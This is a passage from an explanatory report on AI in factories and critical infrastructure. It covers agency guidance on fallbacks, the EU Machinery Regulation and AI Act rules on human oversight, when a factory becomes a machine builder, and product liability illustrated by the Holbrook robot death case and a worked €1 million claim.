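The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a fallback, either conventional automation or manual operation. A generator can return to scheduled maintenance fairly easily, but many plants may not be able to run manually for long. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on the second SANS survey, of 696 practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, while 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know.

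The question was about a plant that had lost its central control system, which is much worse than losing one AI tool. But some processes, such as controlling the two valves at Yokkaichi, have no conventional automation to return to. An AI tool may also fail in the same emergency as other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that in May 2026 CISA advised operators of essential services to prepare to cut their control systems off from vendors and other outside networks for weeks or months. A plant that disconnected in this way would lose any AI tool that runs in the vendor's cloud.

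The only convincing test is to switch the AI off and have the normal shift run the process. The people who would have to do this are often missing from rehearsals. Security leaders told SANS that only 58% of their cyberattack planning exercises required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to attend.

### Later guidance and industry responses

In May 2026 the Australian centre and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It concerns agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the 2025 guidance for governance in OT, but its advice is stricter. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and must not let the agent decide which actions need human approval. The agencies recognise that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

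By that standard, an agent may draft a maintenance report but should not start a corrective action on a reactor, as Schneider Electric's planned agents might if a customer allowed it. The 2025 guidance would permit such an agent if it had thresholds and points for human intervention. The stricter rule is the better default until an owner has tested the agent on its own process. The newer document's suggestion to have several agents approve actions with moderate stakes is weaker, because they may all make the same mistake if they run on the same model.

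Security companies have broadly supported the 2025 guidance, although some sell products it recommends. Fowler praised its emphasis on anomaly detection, which his company sells. In *Where AI belongs in OT and why secure integration matters more than speed*, Sananda, a consultant, argues that AI deployed in an operational technology (OT) environment becomes OT itself and needs the same validation as a physical machine. That rule is useful for a manufacturer whose IT department buys the tool as ordinary software. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, complains that attention to AI's effects on the safety and security of industrial systems lags far behind attention to office IT. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for such systems, but the owners who don't know whether their AI can send commands are evidence for his claim.

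NIST may eventually offer more detail. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST would develop a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require. The planned topics include fail-safe operation, rigorous testing and visibility across the supply chain, but not how much time a person needs to intervene.

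## European machinery and AI law

European law can require companies to provide for human oversight, whereas the security agencies can only recommend it. Two laws cover AI in factories. The Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for the design of machines, including any AI that protects people from those machines. The AI Act covers AI in general and, among the uses it permits, regulates high-risk AI systems most strictly. Under the Act, the vendor is usually the "provider" and the manufacturer using the tool is the "deployer".

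### The 2026 amendment

Under the original plan, both laws would have applied to a machine with high-risk AI. A machine builder could have had to assess the AI safety component under one law and the complete machine under the other, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed this overlap. Members of the European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

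The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a list of product laws. For products in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply alongside the product law. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only a few provisions apply directly, such as the definition of high-risk and the rules on testing in real conditions. The main duties on human oversight, in Articles 14 and 26, do not apply directly.

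Most of the protection should return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add rules to it by 2 August 2028 that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of articles the Commission has to reflect. The list also covers quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but omits Article 26 on the deployer's duties.

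| Date | What starts to apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of a 2006 directive | A new robot with a camera that detects people |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | A tool that assigns packers to belts by their past pace |
| 2 August 2028, at the latest | New machinery rules equivalent to the AI Act's | The robot's camera, if it counts as high-risk AI |

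The application date of 14 January 2027 in the Machinery Regulation as first published no longer holds. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) notes that the Regulation has no transition period and that companies can't contract out of it. A robot that reaches the market on 21 January 2027 has to comply, even if its builder designed it years earlier.

For about 18 months, new machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on AI but not yet the equivalents of Article 14. During that time, builders may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI is safe. EUROGIP cautions that the effect of the move will depend on what the Commission puts into the new rules.

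### Which factory AI is high-risk

AI in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or a machine in its own right, and if an outside body must assess the machine because of risks to health or safety.

The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component" to AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and AI whose failure would endanger them. The term excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of performance, convenience or quality control. The tool that recommends conveyor speeds is therefore not a safety component, provided the PLC's limit and the guard protect people whatever speed it proposes. It would be a safety component if it also had to stop the belt when someone's hand was trapped.

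A camera that inspects brake discs is harder to classify, because the exemption covers only quality control unrelated to safety, and a missed crack could kill a driver. But the camera would also have to meet the second condition, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't list inspection machines among those that need special assessment.

The Regulation lists machines in which a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" performs a safety function. An outside body must assess that system, though not the rest of the machine. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that is trained in the laboratory to recognise people and never changes after delivery. Many industrial vision systems work this way. If a camera that uses such a network falls outside the category, its builder may be able to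 assess it without an outside body, and the camera may then not be high-risk.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle the point. In April 2026, the Commission's expert group on machinery heard that a subgroup was working on AI, and participants asked whether the guide would be binding or only supportive (MEG, 2026). IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, reports that the guide was due in the last quarter of 2026 and that draft chapters on some safety requirements are available.

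Stand-alone systems are classified differently, through Annex III of the AI Act, which lists uses that are high-risk in any industry. These include allocating tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits and evaluating their performance. A tool that puts the quickest packers on the fastest belt would be high-risk, but one that fills shifts purely by availability probably wouldn't. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people, which includes ranking packers by their recorded pace.

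A vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a shift tool before the Act's cut-off date can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to that design. A factory that buys such a tool in 2029 could receive one without the oversight features the Act requires of newer products. The factory should ask the vendor when the design first went on sale and what has changed since.

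### What the provider and the deployer must do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26 covers the deployer's duties. The table combines these two articles with the related rules on instructions and logs.

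| | The provider must | The deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explain what the system can and can't do, including its expected accuracy | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Power | Let overseers disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state | Give overseers the necessary authority and support |
| Attention | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | No specific limit on workload or hours |
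| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Danger | Describe known circumstances that may create risks | Suspend use, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, if following the instructions may create a serious risk |

For the shift tool, this means the supervisor must be able to interpret the ranking and refuse it. The employer must also inform the packers and their representatives before using the tool on them.

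These duties are more useful than a typical review clause. Under Article 26, a factory could leave the checking to a student on placement only if the student had the competence, training and authority for it. The factory would also receive an accuracy figure for the system.

The Act's oversight rules are weakest on attention. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and many students in the life-support experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a similar warning. The Act also doesn't limit how many outputs one person may review in a shift. For some systems that identify people by their faces or fingerprints, it usually requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A factory could adopt that rule for its riskiest decisions, but the Act doesn't require it to.

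"Necessary support" might include enough time. But a supervisor with competence, training, authority and time could still approve every ranking, because each refusal leaves an empty place on the line that the supervisor must explain to the production manager. Sterz and colleagues would count that as a failure of intentions, the only one of their conditions that neither article addresses.

The omission of Article 26 from the Commission's list matters more for machinery because the Machinery Regulation covers how builders design machines and largely leaves the protection of workers who use them to other law. Unless the Commission or a member state adds a rule, a factory will have an AI-specific duty to appoint a competent overseer for its shift tool but not for the camera that keeps a robot from hitting someone.

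A reasonable defence of this is that the camera has to stop the robot within a fraction of a second, so no overseer could improve the decision, and the builder is the one who can make it reliable. But somebody at the factory still has to notice when the lens is dirty or the robot keeps stopping for no reason, and take it out of use if necessary. General workplace safety law covers some of this by requiring employers to keep equipment safe, but in less detail than Article 26.

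Article 4 of the AI Act requires companies to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI. Read literally, it applies to an engineer's chatbot but not to high-risk AI in machinery, because it isn't among the few provisions of the Act that still apply there. This exclusion looks like a drafting accident, and a manufacturer would be wise to train staff for both.

### Giving a tool a new purpose

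Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, even if it writes no software, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a factory buys a tool that finds bottlenecks in production data. A manager notices that the data include each packer's pace and starts using the tool to decide who works on which belt. Because the factory has changed the tool's purpose to a high-risk one, from December 2027 it would need a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. Few packaging firms could manage this without the original vendor's help, because only the vendor knows how the model was trained.

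The vendor ceases to be the provider of that system but must normally cooperate with the new provider. The July amendment specifies that this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

However, a vendor doesn't have to provide this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Eplan's ban on high-risk use probably meets that test, while Siemens may have to give customers more help now that it has dropped its high-risk clause. The exception existed before July, but its wording now expressly covers cooperation as well as documentation. The exception is fair to a vendor that never wanted the risk, but it leaves a factory with all the provider's duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them, which is a strong reason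 not to repurpose such a tool.

A contract clause excluding a use may not protect the vendor if its salespeople have promoted that use. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. If the vendor's brochure shows a manager ranking packers, keeping a copy would help the factory argue that it used the tool as the vendor intended and changed nothing.

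Article 25 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and it isn't among the provisions the Commission is to carry over. If a factory uses a camera sold for counting cartons to stop a robot when someone comes near, it may have a machine builder's duties under the Machinery Regulation but no right under Article 25 to the camera vendor's test results. It would have to secure those by contract beforehand.

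### What the Machinery Regulation requires of AI

Confusingly, the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements are also in an Annex III. For machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with some autonomy, it requires control systems that meet three conditions:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. A robot that learns to pack cartons faster may not learn to reach across the aisle.
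- Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions, and these records must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

Other provisions reinforce the first condition. The builder sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change them in ways that could be dangerous. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard either.

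The data kept under the recording rule serve "exclusively" to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies. Plant staff might learn a lot from them, for example that the camera is slow to recognize people in dark overalls, but the Regulation gives staff no right to see the data, so a buyer should ask for access when it orders the machine. The AI Act's logs, by contrast, are meant partly to help deployers monitor their systems.

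The third condition doesn't specify who makes the correction or how quickly. Pressing the robot's stop button and installing a software update from the builder two weeks later could both count as corrections. The phrase "at all times" suggests that someone on the night shift must at least be able to make the robot safe.

The Regulation also ranks methods of protection. The builder must first eliminate a hazard or reduce it through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. A builder can't leave a robot unguarded and simply instruct operators in the manual to check each movement. Emergency stops may only supplement other protection.

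### Whether these rules conflict with oversight

Two requirements in the same annex seem to discourage human oversight. Builders must limit the need for operators to intervene, and they must take into account the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

The rule on intervention is in the maintenance section, between the rules on disconnecting the power and cleaning inside the machine. It seems aimed mainly at people who have to reach into equipment, for example to clear a jam. Even if it applies more widely, it requires any unavoidable intervention to be easy and safe, which is also what an overseer needs from a stop control.

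The rule on concentration is older than today's AI, since the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2000)899* (2000), part of a proposal for an earlier machinery law, contains the same phrase. The rule is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing fatigue and stress as far as possible, so it doesn't forbid all monitoring. But it conflicts with one kind of human oversight, as the table shows for a robot that packs cartons.

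| Oversight of the robot | Does it let a person intervene? | Does it fit the ergonomic principles? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone watches the robot all shift | Yes, while they stay alert | No, it requires lengthy concentration |
| Someone approves every movement | Yes | No, and the robot also sets the pace of work |
| An alarm calls someone, who can stop the robot | Yes, if there is time to respond | Yes, if alarms are few and clear |
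| Engineers set limits and review the records each week | Only between reviews | Yes |

The two laws do conflict, but a factory can comply with both by combining the last two arrangements. The conflict mostly rules out oversight that wouldn't have worked even without the ergonomic rules, because the first two arrangements rely on sustained attention, which people in the control-room experiments found hard to maintain.

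Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to "duly monitor" a system. If the Commission copies those words into the Machinery Regulation without explanation, a cautious machine builder might conclude that someone has to watch the system continuously. The new rule should specify that alarms and periodic checks can be enough.

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation can also conflict over when an operator may override an AI. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to disregard or reverse an AI's output, but when the AI performs a safety function, that output may be a command to stop the machine. Suppose the camera mistakes a coat on a fence for a person and halts the robot. If the operator could tell the system to ignore the figure, she could also make it ignore a real person. The Machinery Regulation bars operators from changing safety settings in a way that could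 create danger, so she should have to remove the coat and then restart the robot deliberately.

Both rules make sense if the right to override depends on whether the override stops the machine or runs it. Anyone should be able to override the AI to stop a machine, but if a safety function has stopped it, nobody should be able to run it until the cause is gone. Article 14 allows this because overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate".

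### When the factory becomes the machine builder

A factory that changes a machine in a way that affects its safety can take on the machine builder's legal duties. Under the old directive, national bodies, builders and safety experts had to decide for themselves which changes required a new assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Germany issued guidance on this, which its labour ministry revised in 2015. The *Interpretation Paper "Substantial Modification to Machinery"* from BAuA, the country's occupational safety institute, gives new control software as one example of a change that may require a new assessment.

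The Machinery Regulation now defines a "substantial modification". A change to a machine already on the market or in use qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes it by physical or digital means, so software counts.
2. The machine builder did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either a new guard or protective device that makes it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

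The fourth condition makes the definition narrower than one might expect. Suppose an engineer loads AI-written code onto a machine and it accidentally removes an interlock. The change could easily hurt someone, but it may not be a "substantial modification", because the remedy is to restore the old code rather than add a guard. The definition determines who has to reassess the machine and does not show whether a change is safe.

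Anyone who substantially modifies a machine must reassess it, prepare the documentation and declare on their sole responsibility that it complies. In a production line, this applies only to the machines whose safety the change affects. According to Osborne Clarke, the Regulation can also apply to older machines when they are substantially modified, so a robot bought in 2015 could need an assessment under the new rules in 2027.

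An AI tool that suggests the change doesn't carry it out. If an integrator does the work on the factory's instructions, the two companies should agree in writing which of them will assess the machine, though they can't agree that neither has to. If the tool makes the change by itself, the responsible party is probably the company that gave it permission to do so, which will usually be the factory. (Who pays compensation if the change injures someone is a separate matter.)

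### Two changes to a robot's speed

Suppose a small robot places pouches in cartons beside a packer, with no fence between them. Malisa and Reiff-Stephan (2025), in *Auswirkung der neuen gesetzlichen und normativen Regelungen auf Industrieroboter-Systeme*, describe the lighter class of robot in the standard ISO 10218, to which this one belongs. Robots in this class may weigh at most 10 kilograms per manipulator and move at no more than 250 millimetres a second. The robot currently runs at 150 millimetres a second, and its builder's risk assessment covers work next to people at any speed up to 250.

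An AI tool recommends a speed of 220 millimetres a second. The process engineer checks the builder's instructions, tries the new speed and approves it. The change is not a substantial modification, because the builder foresaw this speed and the robot needs no new protection. The factory remains a user, but it still has to consider whether the packer can keep up.

Later the tool recommends 600 millimetres per second, and an integrator loads software that removes the robot's speed limit. In the half second a packer might need to react, the robot now travels 30 centimetres, compared with 12.5 at its old maximum. Its kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it is nearly six times as high at 600 as at 250, and a blow could do far more harm. The factory decides it needs a laser scanner to slow the robot whenever somebody comes close, and the integrator has to reprogram the safety controller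 to use the scanner's signal.

This meets all four conditions. The change is digital, the builder did not plan for it, it increases the risk of injury, and it requires a protective device that alters the safety control system. The table adds two variations.

| Change the AI suggests | Protection it requires | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| From 150 to 220 mm/s, within the builder's range | None | No |
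| From 150 to 600 mm/s | A scanner connected to the safety controller | Yes |
| From 150 to 600 mm/s, in a place where nobody needs to work beside the robot | A fixed fence, with no change to the safety controls | Probably not |
| From 150 to 600 mm/s, which might tip the robot over | Stronger anchoring to the floor | Yes |

The third row shows that the same speed can have different legal effects depending on the plant's layout, which the AI tool may have no information about. The factory also can't avoid the duties in the second row by leaving out the scanner, because the test is whether the change requires the protection. A factory that tried this would have a machine that had not been assessed and a packer without protection.

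The tool's screen may show 220 and 600 in the same way, each as a number beside an "approve" button. The engineer needs to know the builder's range before she approves either one, and the controller should enforce that range, as with the conveyor. The factory can also ask for a wider range when it buys the robot. If the builder has assessed speeds up to 600 and supplied the scanner from the start, a later move to 600 is a change the builder planned for.

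## Who is liable when a worker is hurt

A factory that obeys machinery law can still have an accident, and someone then has to pay for the harm. According to Manufacturing Dive, researchers found 77 robot-related accidents, with 93 injuries, in US safety records from 2015 to 2022. One fatal accident, at a Michigan car-parts plant in 2015, led to years of litigation. The court had to decide whether the company that designed the system could blame a worker for not following the procedure. The accident did not involve AI, but a vendor could make the same argument about an engineer who approved faulty AI output.

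### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, which made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Ventra's affiliate Flex-N-Gate had bought robots from Fanuc and hired an integrator, Prodomax, to turn them into automated lines. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes a line of six zones separated by walls that could rise and fall. To enter a zone, a technician pressed a button outside its door, waited for a green light and locked the door open. The PLC program stopped that zone's robots, raised its walls and left the other zones running.

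On 7 July 2015 a robot jammed while reaching over a lowered wall into the next zone. Holbrook had shut down the robot's own zone, but she had to work in the next one to free it. She climbed over the wall, which stood 37 inches (94 centimetres) above a platform, instead of walking round to the second zone's door, so that zone was still running. Robots from a third zone could still reach into it. Sensors in the second zone could register a part as missing if it had shifted by four millimetres. They apparently did so after she moved the jammed robot, and a robot from the third zone brought in a new part and crushed her head.

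Within hours, the line had a new program that shut down all the zones involved whenever anyone opened a single door.

### Why she could not sue her employer

Employers have the broadest safety duties. US federal law requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure people. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work makes them responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of the job, and workers' own duties don't reduce that responsibility. A vendor's contract can add to the factory's legal duties but can't remove them.

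Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers* reports that safety inspectors fined the plant $7,000 because it wasn't using the lockout procedure when Holbrook entered. According to the court record, the procedure was mandatory, so the plant seems to have had a rule it didn't enforce.

An employer that breaks its safety duties risks a fine, but in the US its own workers usually can't sue it for negligence. They receive workers' compensation instead, which pays whether or not anyone was at fault. In a case involving the supermarket chain Safeway, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this as a "compensation bargain", in which employees get faster and more certain payment but give up the larger damages they might have won in court. California makes exceptions, such as for conduct that isn't a normal part of the employment relationship.

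Ventra stopped paying Holbrook's widower, William, in April 2016, claiming that his wife had been acting outside the scope of her job, according to an earlier opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. The two sides settled for $125,000.

Injured workers and their families usually can't sue the employer, so they have a strong reason to sue suppliers, even when the employer did more to cause the accident. The robotics technician Peter Hinterdobler sued Tesla and Fanuc in 2025 for $51 million. He alleges that a robot arm struck him in 2023 while he was helping an engineer take the robot apart at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. Manufacturing Dive reports that Tesla asked the court to dismiss the case because workers' compensation was his only remedy. Fanuc, which didn't employ him, can't use that defence. The reported allegations concern a mechanical release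 of force and don't mention AI.

### Which suppliers stayed in the case

William Holbrook sued Prodomax, Flex-N-Gate, Fanuc and two other equipment companies in 2017 over the death of a Michigan worker killed by a robot. He argued that the robot should never have been able to reach her, so the accident itself proved that the design was defective, as Khoury summarises in *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*. One robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines was involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

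Flex-N-Gate argued that workers' compensation barred the widower's claim if it and Ventra were one company, and that it wasn't responsible for what Ventra's staff had done if they were separate. The court refused to drop the company from the case in 2020, because evidence had emerged that Flex-N-Gate's own employees had helped test and install the line. Flex-N-Gate left the case a year later, when both sides agreed that it was neither the maker nor the seller of the line under Michigan's product liability law.

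| Company | What it controlled | Position by October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ventra, the employer | Lockout and daily work | Settled for $125,000, fined $7,000, not a defendant |
| Flex-N-Gate, the buyer | The order for the line and the robots | No longer liable to the widower |
| Fanuc, the robot maker | The robots | Out of the case by agreement |
| Prodomax, the integrator | The layout, the walls and the PLC program | Still facing the product claims |

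These rulings decided who could be sued and did not measure anyone's share of the blame.

The widower also argued that programming the PLC was a service, which would have let him sue for ordinary negligence without Michigan's cap on damages in product cases. The court disagreed and treated the program as part of the assembly line's design. Alexander and Stegmaier, who write from a defence lawyer's perspective, believe this was the first decision to recognise software as a product under a state's product liability law. They note that software companies would normally want the opposite result, because product liability can apply even to a company that took reasonable care.

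Prodomax's main defence was that Holbrook had misused the line, and her widower accepted that she had. Under Michigan law, misuse protects a maker only if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Prodomax had put up the walls partly to stop people climbing between zones, so the court found that it had foreseen this misuse. It made no difference that Prodomax intended everyone to follow the rules, or that nobody had reported wall-climbing before.

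### If an AI tool had written the program

Suppose an AI tool had written the zone logic and an engineer at Prodomax had approved it. Prodomax would probably still be responsible for the logic, because the court's reasoning depends on what the program does, not on how Prodomax produced it. The AI vendor might also become a defendant, and it would presumably argue that the engineer should have found the fault.

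That argument has the same weakness as Prodomax's. Eplan warns in its terms that wrong answers can look flawless. Although the warning is meant to protect the vendor, a claimant could cite it as evidence that the vendor expected reviewers to miss some errors, which might help to show that the mistake was foreseeable. Alexander and Stegmaier also doubt that click-through terms will count for as much in injury cases as the companies that write them hope.

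A company whose system was in control can still be liable when the person supervising it wasn't paying attention. Τα Νέα's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reports that a federal judge upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver had turned on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car went past a stop sign at about 100 kilometres an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman. A factory case could end differently, because trained staff operate the machine, while the car was sold to the public.

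### The new EU rules on defective products

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. AI tools already in factories mostly stay under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. If a country misses the deadline, an injured worker normally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

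(The directive uses "manufacturer" for the company that makes the product, which here means the vendor or the machine builder.)

The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs in a controller or in the cloud. The injured person has to prove the injury, a defect and the link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or people are entitled to expect, taking into account how they will foreseeably use it and whether it keeps learning after the sale. The vendor also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls, so it matters less to the worker whether the fault was there from the start or came with a later update.

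Liability for AI-written controller code is unclear. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and neither is "mere source code". A vendor could argue that its tool only supplied information, which the factory's engineer turned into a running program. The worker could respond that the defective product is the tool itself, which is software. Courts will have to decide between these views.

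The directive should make it easier for injured workers to prove their claims. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that it introduces duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that a claimant can rely on. If a worker presents a plausible claim, the court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the vendor refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The vendor can rebut all these presumptions.

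No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. But the directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for work, so the factory would have to recover the cost of a ruined pump under its contract, subject to any cap in that contract.

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who claim that somebody used or supplied an AI system carelessly. Bauer reports that the Commission withdrew it from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and has planned no successor, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's rules. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that the proposal excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop whether or not that person did anything useful.

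### A claim for €1 million

Suppose an engineer asks an AI tool for the pump routine with a stop for a low supply tank. The tool writes the stop but reads the level sensor the wrong way round, and the engineer approves it. Months later the pump runs dry, a seal fails and corrosive cleaning fluid burns a technician who had nothing to do with the code. Her losses come to €1 million. The example makes these legal assumptions:

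- The vendor put the tool on the market after 9 December 2026, in a country that has implemented the directive.
- A court finds that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury.
- National law protects the employer from its workers' claims unless it acted deliberately, as German law does. It does not reduce the claim against the vendor for that reason.
- If the contract is silent, the vendor can recover part of the money from the manufacturer, and a court would put the manufacturer's share at 40%.

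The technician's accident insurer pays €300,000 for her treatment and lost wages, regardless of who was at fault. The insurer then recovers this sum from the vendor, and the technician claims the other €700,000 directly from the vendor, which therefore pays €1 million in all. The vendor can't deduct anything for the engineer's mistake, because under the directive a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the injured person receives.

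Next, the vendor turns to the manufacturer. The contract now matters a great deal, as the table shows with invented shares.

| What the two companies agreed | Vendor finally bears | Manufacturer finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| The manufacturer must review all output, and the court raises its share to half | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| The manufacturer indemnifies the vendor in full | €0 | €1,000,000 |
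| The same, but the manufacturer can pay only €250,000 | €750,000 | €250,000 |
| The vendor indemnifies the manufacturer | €1,000,000 | €0 |

The technician and her insurer receive €1 million in every row. The review clause helps the vendor show that the factory promised to check the code and did so badly, but a court might give the clause little weight if the vendor knew how often reviewers miss such faults. In some countries, the law that protects the employer from its workers' claims also protects it from the vendor's, so the vendor would pay the whole sum in the first two rows.

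A review clause could also affect the first stage, before anyone pays. The vendor may argue that a tool sold with a clear instruction to check its output is not defective. This argument has some force because the court considers a product's instructions when deciding what safety people can expect. But according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

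If the engineer who approved the code is also the person who gets hurt, the directive allows a court to reduce her compensation for her own fault. If the court put her fault at 30%, the vendor would owe her €700,000 instead of €1 million. A duty to review can therefore reduce the reviewer's compensation, while a colleague hurt beside her would receive the full amount. If she had also personally promised to indemnify the vendor by clicking to accept the tool's terms, as Eplan's wording might suggest, she would have to give her compensation back. A court should refuse to enforce that promise, because doing so would amount to the exclusion of liability that the directive forbids.

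No contract clause between the two companies protects the technician if the vendor is insolvent. She may be able to claim from another company, such as the importer if the tool came from outside the EU. If the fault lay in the underlying AI model, she could claim the full amount from the model supplier, though she can't collect it twice.

### Indemnities in practice

An indemnity protects a company only if it is part of the contract, and companies often disagree about whether it is. Flex-N-Gate's standard terms required Prodomax to defend and indemnify it, while the terms in Prodomax's quotation did not. Each company claimed that its own terms governed the order, which was worth about $3.5 million. In October 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan left a jury to decide whether the quotation was an offer. If it was, Flex-N-Gate had accepted it and the indemnity did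 not apply.

By then the widower's claims against Flex-N-Gate had failed, so the companies were fighting only over Flex-N-Gate's legal bills, which had accumulated over four and a half years. The clause had exceptions for injuries caused by Flex-N-Gate's own specifications or by poor maintenance. The court held that Prodomax would still have to pay for the defence if the clause applied, because the exceptions did not cover the widower's claim that nobody had warned his wife of the line's dangers. A factory that wants this protection from an AI vendor should therefore ask for a duty to defend as well as an indemnity.

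Sometimes the machine builder seeks money from the employer. Quimbee's *Brown Machine Inc v Hercules Inc* describes a builder that paid an injured worker and then sued the worker's employer under an indemnity clause in the builder's order acknowledgment. The builder won at trial, but the Missouri Court of Appeals reversed in 1989 because the employer had not agreed to the clause. An employer that does agree to such a clause can end up paying for an injury that its own worker could not sue it for.

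An indemnity clause may cover less than the buyer hoped, even when both sides accept it. After a jury awarded more than $24 million to people injured in a car with defective brakes, Nissan tried to recover the money from Continental, which had supplied some of the parts. Taft's *Sixth Circuit Narrowly Interprets Indemnity Provision in Auto Part Supply Contract* reports that the appeals court read the clause narrowly. An AI tool's error may likewise arise from a combination of the model, the vendor's software and the factory's own data, so the clause should state what happens in that case.

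### Blame without control

In the €1 million example, the engineer will probably pay nothing, because employers generally pay for mistakes their staff make at work. But she may lose her job, and in some countries she could face prosecution. Her name is on the approval, while the people who trained the model, chose the tool and set her workload are harder to identify.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts focused on the operators and pilots.

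Ben Green, who studies public policy, made a related criticism of government rules in 2022. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people often can't do what the policies expect. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's warning that such policies "create a loophole" through which agencies can adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works before the agency adopts it.

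Factories differ from welfare offices and courts, where the person affected usually has no part in running the system. In a factory, physical tests can also show whether a pump stops. But the criticism applies to a vendor that sells a tool with a known error rate, requires review, and then blames the reviewer for every undetected error. Competent reviewers also miss errors. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. If a vendor or manufacturer can predict such errors, it is hard to justify blaming the reviewer for each one.

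### The case for a named decision-maker

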